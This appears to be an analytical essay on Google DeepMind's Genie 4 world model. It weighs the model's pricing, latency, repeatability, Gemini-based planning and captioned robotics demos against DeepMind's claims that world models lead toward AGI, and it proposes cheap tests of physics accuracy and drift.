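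### From trusted testers to developers

At first only selected testers could use Genie 4, according to Gangwar's *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026). On 18 November Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers through Project Genie, as Rivas and Kumar announced in *Genie 4 is now available* (2026). Subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan could join a waiting list, as らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026) reported. On 19 November Google announced in *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) that developers could call the model from their own software.

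Genie 4 generates a world from text, an image or both, and runs it at the same resolution and speed as Genie 3. It also generates sound in real time, including footsteps, crowd noise and characters talking to the user. While the world is running, the user can type instructions to change the weather, move the camera or add a character. DeepMind had shown typed changes with Genie 3 in August 2025 but left them out of Project Genie in January, so they were new to subscribers.

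Sessions did not get much longer. Google DeepMind's product page *Genie 4* lists a limit of "around a minute of continuous interaction". The Verge reported about two minutes, according to the summary in gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). Google raised the limit for the older Genie 3 in Project Genie to three minutes, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026). A subscriber who wants a longer session therefore has to choose the older model. All of these limits are far below the hours of continuous interaction that agents would need for proper training.

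Developer access matters more for DeepMind's argument, because Google now offers the model for training robots and agents as well as for prototypes and design. In January, people outside Google could only steer Genie by hand. They can now try to connect an agent, but they will run into problems with cost, repeatability and delay.

Google charges $17.50 per million tokens for video with sound, which 凤凰网 puts at about $6.05 a minute, or $363 an hour. The two prices imply about 240 tokens per frame:

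24 frames × 60 seconds × 240 tokens × $17.50 / 1,000,000 ≈ $6.05

At that price, generating as many hours of experience as the 2,541 hours of human play that Hafner and colleagues used for Dreamer 4 would cost about $920,000. It would also take about five months, if each one-minute session counts as one of the 1,000 daily requests that Google's published tiers allow its largest customers. DeepMind's own researchers presumably pay much less. For anyone else, an hour with a real robot arm and somebody to watch it may well be cheaper, which would make safety the stronger half of Parker-Holder's argument that real practice is dangerous and costly.

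Genie 4's worlds are still hard to repeat. It generates each frame from a rolling window of recent ones and stores no 3D scene, and users can't resume a session after it ends. Sharma and colleagues trained their robot controller by comparing eight attempts at the same task from the same starting scene. A developer could give Genie 4 the same opening picture eight times, but whatever lies outside the picture may differ. If a doorway just out of view is wide in three of the worlds and narrow in the other five, the agent will get through more often in those three, and training will reinforce what it did there even if its actions were no better.

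On a fast network, the picture takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press, or roughly 5 to 12 frames. A car moving at 20 meters a second covers 4 to 10 meters in that time. Reviewers had complained about slow controls in January, when it was unclear whether the internet connection or the model caused the delay. Since the delay remains on a fast network, much of it probably comes from Google's system. An agent that learned to brake in such a world could learn to brake too early for a real car.

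### Gemini plans and Genie 4 draws

Google DeepMind only outlines what each model does. Gemini Omni, which generates video, "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior". Other Gemini models interpret the user's prompts, make plans as the world changes and help keep it coherent. According to gen-ai.news's summary of The Verge's report, Gemini 3.8 Flash does this work. Google DeepMind doesn't explain on the product page how Omni anchors the simulations. Omni could have supplied training videos, or Genie 4 could have started as a copy of it.

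If a user types that a candle falls onto a curtain, a planner can work out that the curtain should catch fire, smoke should follow and anyone nearby should back away. It can then describe these events in order to a second model, which keeps drawing 24 frames a second. The published delays are consistent with this arrangement. A typed change takes one to two seconds to appear, several times as long as the response to a key press, and Genie 4 draws another 24 to 48 frames in the meantime.

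The Decoder's headline, repeated in gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026), compares Genie 4's design to agent designs older than language models. The summary describes a fast system that generates the world and a slower reasoning system meant to stop the simulation from drifting or contradicting itself.

This design bears on two of the reasons people at DeepMind have given for thinking that world models lead toward AGI. The first is that Hassabis treats the ability to generate a scene as a sign of understanding it. If Genie 4 needs Gemini to work out that a curtain burns, then part of the understanding is in a model trained largely on language, and a convincing fire is weaker evidence of what the video model has learned. The second is consistency, which the Genie team called "emergent" in Genie 3 in August 2025, but some of Genie 4's coherence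 comes from a deliberately added planner.

The other reason is that an agent could test actions in a world model before taking them. That would require information to flow from Genie to Gemini, so that Gemini could compare the likely results of its options and choose one. Google DeepMind describes the reverse in Genie 4, where Gemini's plans shape the simulation. The same connection might one day help Gemini plan its own actions, and building it is useful engineering, but so far it improves simulations for users and not Gemini's decisions.

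### A robot that follows captions

Google DeepMind also shows a robotics experiment in which a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed plan for completing a task. Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the simulation. Google DeepMind says this "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations".

To see what such an experiment can establish, add the captions, c, to the general formula for a world model:

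P(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, c₁, …, cₜ)

Suppose a robot has to move a checkers piece. If the model's input is an action, such as closing the fingers by two centimetres at a certain point above the board, the model has to predict whether the fingers catch the piece. But a caption such as "the robot picks up the piece and puts it two squares ahead" already contains the outcome. A model that follows its captions well will show the move succeeding, even if a real robot with the same hand would have knocked the pieces over.

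The experiment is therefore evidence that a language model can direct a generated scene through several steps, and that the scene can change to match them. It's also a reasonable check on whether Argon's plan puts the steps in a sensible order. It can't show that a robot could carry out the plan, because captions don't specify how far to move each joint or how hard to grip. Choromanski and colleagues could test robot controllers in a video model because they gave the model planned arm positions instead of captions.

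Some captions leave more for Genie 4 to predict. "A gust of wind blows across the table" gives a cause but not which objects move, so a researcher could learn something from the result. But one of Google DeepMind's examples shows that text can override physics. In a section on directing complex events, where the company promises "plausible cause-and-effect sequences", a robot arm dispenses liquid into a laboratory plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". Dispensing liquid from a pipette doesn't normally cause sparks. Adding them on request is useful to a filmmaker, but an engineer testing a laboratory robot needs a model that leaves them out.

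Two weeks before the Genie 4 announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) described a similar experiment that used Gemini Omni instead of Genie. Argon directed a pair of robot hands to spell its name with five Scrabble tiles. Over 33 steps, it wrote captions with exact times, looked at selected frames of the resulting video and revised its instructions. This loop is more informative than a fixed plan because Argon could notice errors in the video and try to correct them.

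Rao also published the instructions given to Argon, which required it to describe one simple movement at a time, keep the idle hand out of the camera's view of the objects, and state explicitly which parts of the table become empty when an object moves. A reliable world model would not need the last instruction. Its inclusion suggests that Omni sometimes left a copy of the object behind, or at least that Google's engineers thought it might.

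Rao's team used a different kind of simulation for a task on a real robot. Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to step on the pedal of a trash bin and drop soda cans inside. Argon first built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator, and practiced balancing on three legs in the simulation. That choice makes sense because balance depends on weights and forces that a physics engine can calculate but that a generated video can't supply.

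Argon can also build such simulations from a robot's camera images, video of a person at work or a sketch on paper. This weakens one of the main arguments for generated worlds, that conventional simulations are expensive to build by hand. If a Gemini model can do much of that work, robotics teams could get new scenes cheaply and still have exact positions and forces. Generated worlds would still have the advantage for crowds, weather, cloth and anything else that is hard to write down as rules. Rao's examples are demonstrations, so it is too early to tell how often the method works.

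### What changed in the claim about AGI

With Genie 4, Google DeepMind reused the phrase from August 2025, "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", this time to describe the ability to explore "an unlimited range of realistic environments". It also says that "training and testing AI agents in truer-to-life environments" brings their successful deployment in the physical world closer.

| | What leads toward AGI | How Genie is supposed to help |
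|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | World models | Agents can train in an unlimited curriculum of simulated environments |
| January 2026 | Systems that can navigate the diversity of the real world | DeepMind developed Genie 3 "to meet this challenge" |
| Autumn 2026 | The ability to explore an unlimited range of realistic environments | Agents can train and be tested in more lifelike environments before they work in the physical world |

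The new version of the claim keeps the stepping stone metaphor and the word "unlimited" from the first version. It drops the words "We believe", with which Parker-Holder and Fruchter had introduced the claim in their 2025 NeurIPS abstract. It also mentions agents again, after the January post left them out.

In 2025, though, the stepping stone was a kind of AI system, and now it is an ability to explore. It is unclear from the sentence who does the exploring. If agents do, the claim is that wide experience is important for general intelligence. Silver and Sutton would accept that claim, but it doesn't require the experience to come from a video model. If people using Project Genie do, it is hard to see any connection with AGI.

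The word "realistic" is also new, and it fits poorly with "unlimited". Google DeepMind shows Genie 4 generating a landscape made entirely of stained glass and a race between dragons. There is no limit to worlds of that sort, but they have no real counterpart to match. An environment can be realistic only where the model has learned how similar places behave, which limits the range of realistic environments.

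The mention of testing improves the claim, because testing requires less of the simulation than training does and is better supported by evidence. "Truer-to-life" is also a modest comparison, since Genie 4 could be more realistic than Genie 3 and still be far from reality. The second sentence is therefore easier to defend than the first, but it supports the first only if AGI includes physical skill.

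Training agents in Genie 4 is still a plan. Google DeepMind's list of "future applications" includes worlds where agents such as SIMA can learn new skills. In May, Rivas and colleagues had said that Genie already enabled agents to learn. The published experiments behind that statement used Genie 3, and their results may not carry over to Genie 4, which has a different design and a session limit of about a minute.

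In May, Parker-Holder had been more specific about where more lifelike worlds might help. According to Heise's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, he said that robotics teams still have to solve the control problem of getting a robot to reliably grasp any object or walk on any surface. After that, robots will have to understand how people behave in unpredictable situations, which is where he sees the greatest potential for world models. This would explain why DeepMind put so much work into speech and human movement, which do little to help a robot learn to grip a mug.

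The idea is attractive because a robot can't practice on thousands of real strangers, and a physics engine has no rules for how a person reacts when a robot blocks the corridor. But the predictions are hard to check. A researcher can film a falling cup and compare it with a prediction, but two people in the same corridor may behave quite differently, so a single recording is weak evidence of whether the model is right. Parker-Holder expects the model to be most useful in this area, but Google DeepMind lists complex interactions between users, independent agents and their surroundings as an unsolved research problem for Genie 4.

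### Convincing worlds and untested physics

In TechRadar, Eric Hal Schwartz called Genie 4 extraordinary technology but complained that Google seemed unable to announce an achievement without bringing AGI into it. He accepts that there is science behind the claim, but calls his reaction skeptical, "or perhaps cynical". His main argument is that a convincing fake world doesn't prove understanding of the real one. This is sound, but it applies only to the argument from understanding. An agent could still learn something useful in a world generated by a system that understood nothing, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did in an inaccurate model of Doom.

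Google DeepMind warns that visual details can shift and that objects may not stay the same while they are out of view. These problems get worse as the simulation runs on, after several complicated edits and when the user moves around the scene. The Decoder also noticed visible errors in longer sessions, according to gen-ai.news. An agent that looks for a tool, leaves the room and comes back would be moving around the scene and would have had the tool out of view. If the tool has changed into something else, the agent will learn not to rely on its memory of where it left things.

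Other acknowledged limits include inaccurate sound, imperfect copies of real places and text that is often legible only if it appears in the opening description. Illegible text would affect a delivery robot that has to read door numbers or a car that has to read signs.

The demonstration videos don't show how serious the drift is. Google DeepMind says they are recordings of real-time use but that it shortened the sequences, so viewers don't see how a full session ends. The prompts printed with the videos offer a few hints. One, for an underwater scene, asks for exactly two axolotls, repeats that there must be no more, and ends with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!" This may hint that the model makes such mistakes, though people who use image generators often write these warnings out of habit.

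The product page gives no error rate, no score on a physics test and no comparison with Genie 3 beyond the statement that Genie 4 is more realistic. Progress is hard to measure partly because the field lacks agreed measures. In May the Genie team told Heise that companies were building very different things under the name "world model" and that these could hardly be compared directly. "Compared to LLMs, we are in 2021," they said, referring to the year before ChatGPT appeared.

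That is a fair description of the market, but researchers can still compare a single model with reality, as Physics-IQ already does for video models. Five-second Genie 4 clips for every event and camera angle in that test would total 16.5 minutes of video and cost about $100. Genie 4 accepts still images but not live video, so the fairest events would be those that begin at rest, such as a ball at the top of a ramp. The experimenter would have to describe only the cause, such as someone letting go of the ball, and leave Genie 4 to predict where it rolls.

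Drift would be just as cheap to measure. A developer could start a hundred worlds from the same photograph of a table, turn the camera away for ten seconds and back, and count how often every object is still there. At 20 seconds each, the hundred runs would cost about $200. Running half of them with Gemini's planning switched off would show how much of the consistency comes from the planner, but only Google could do that.
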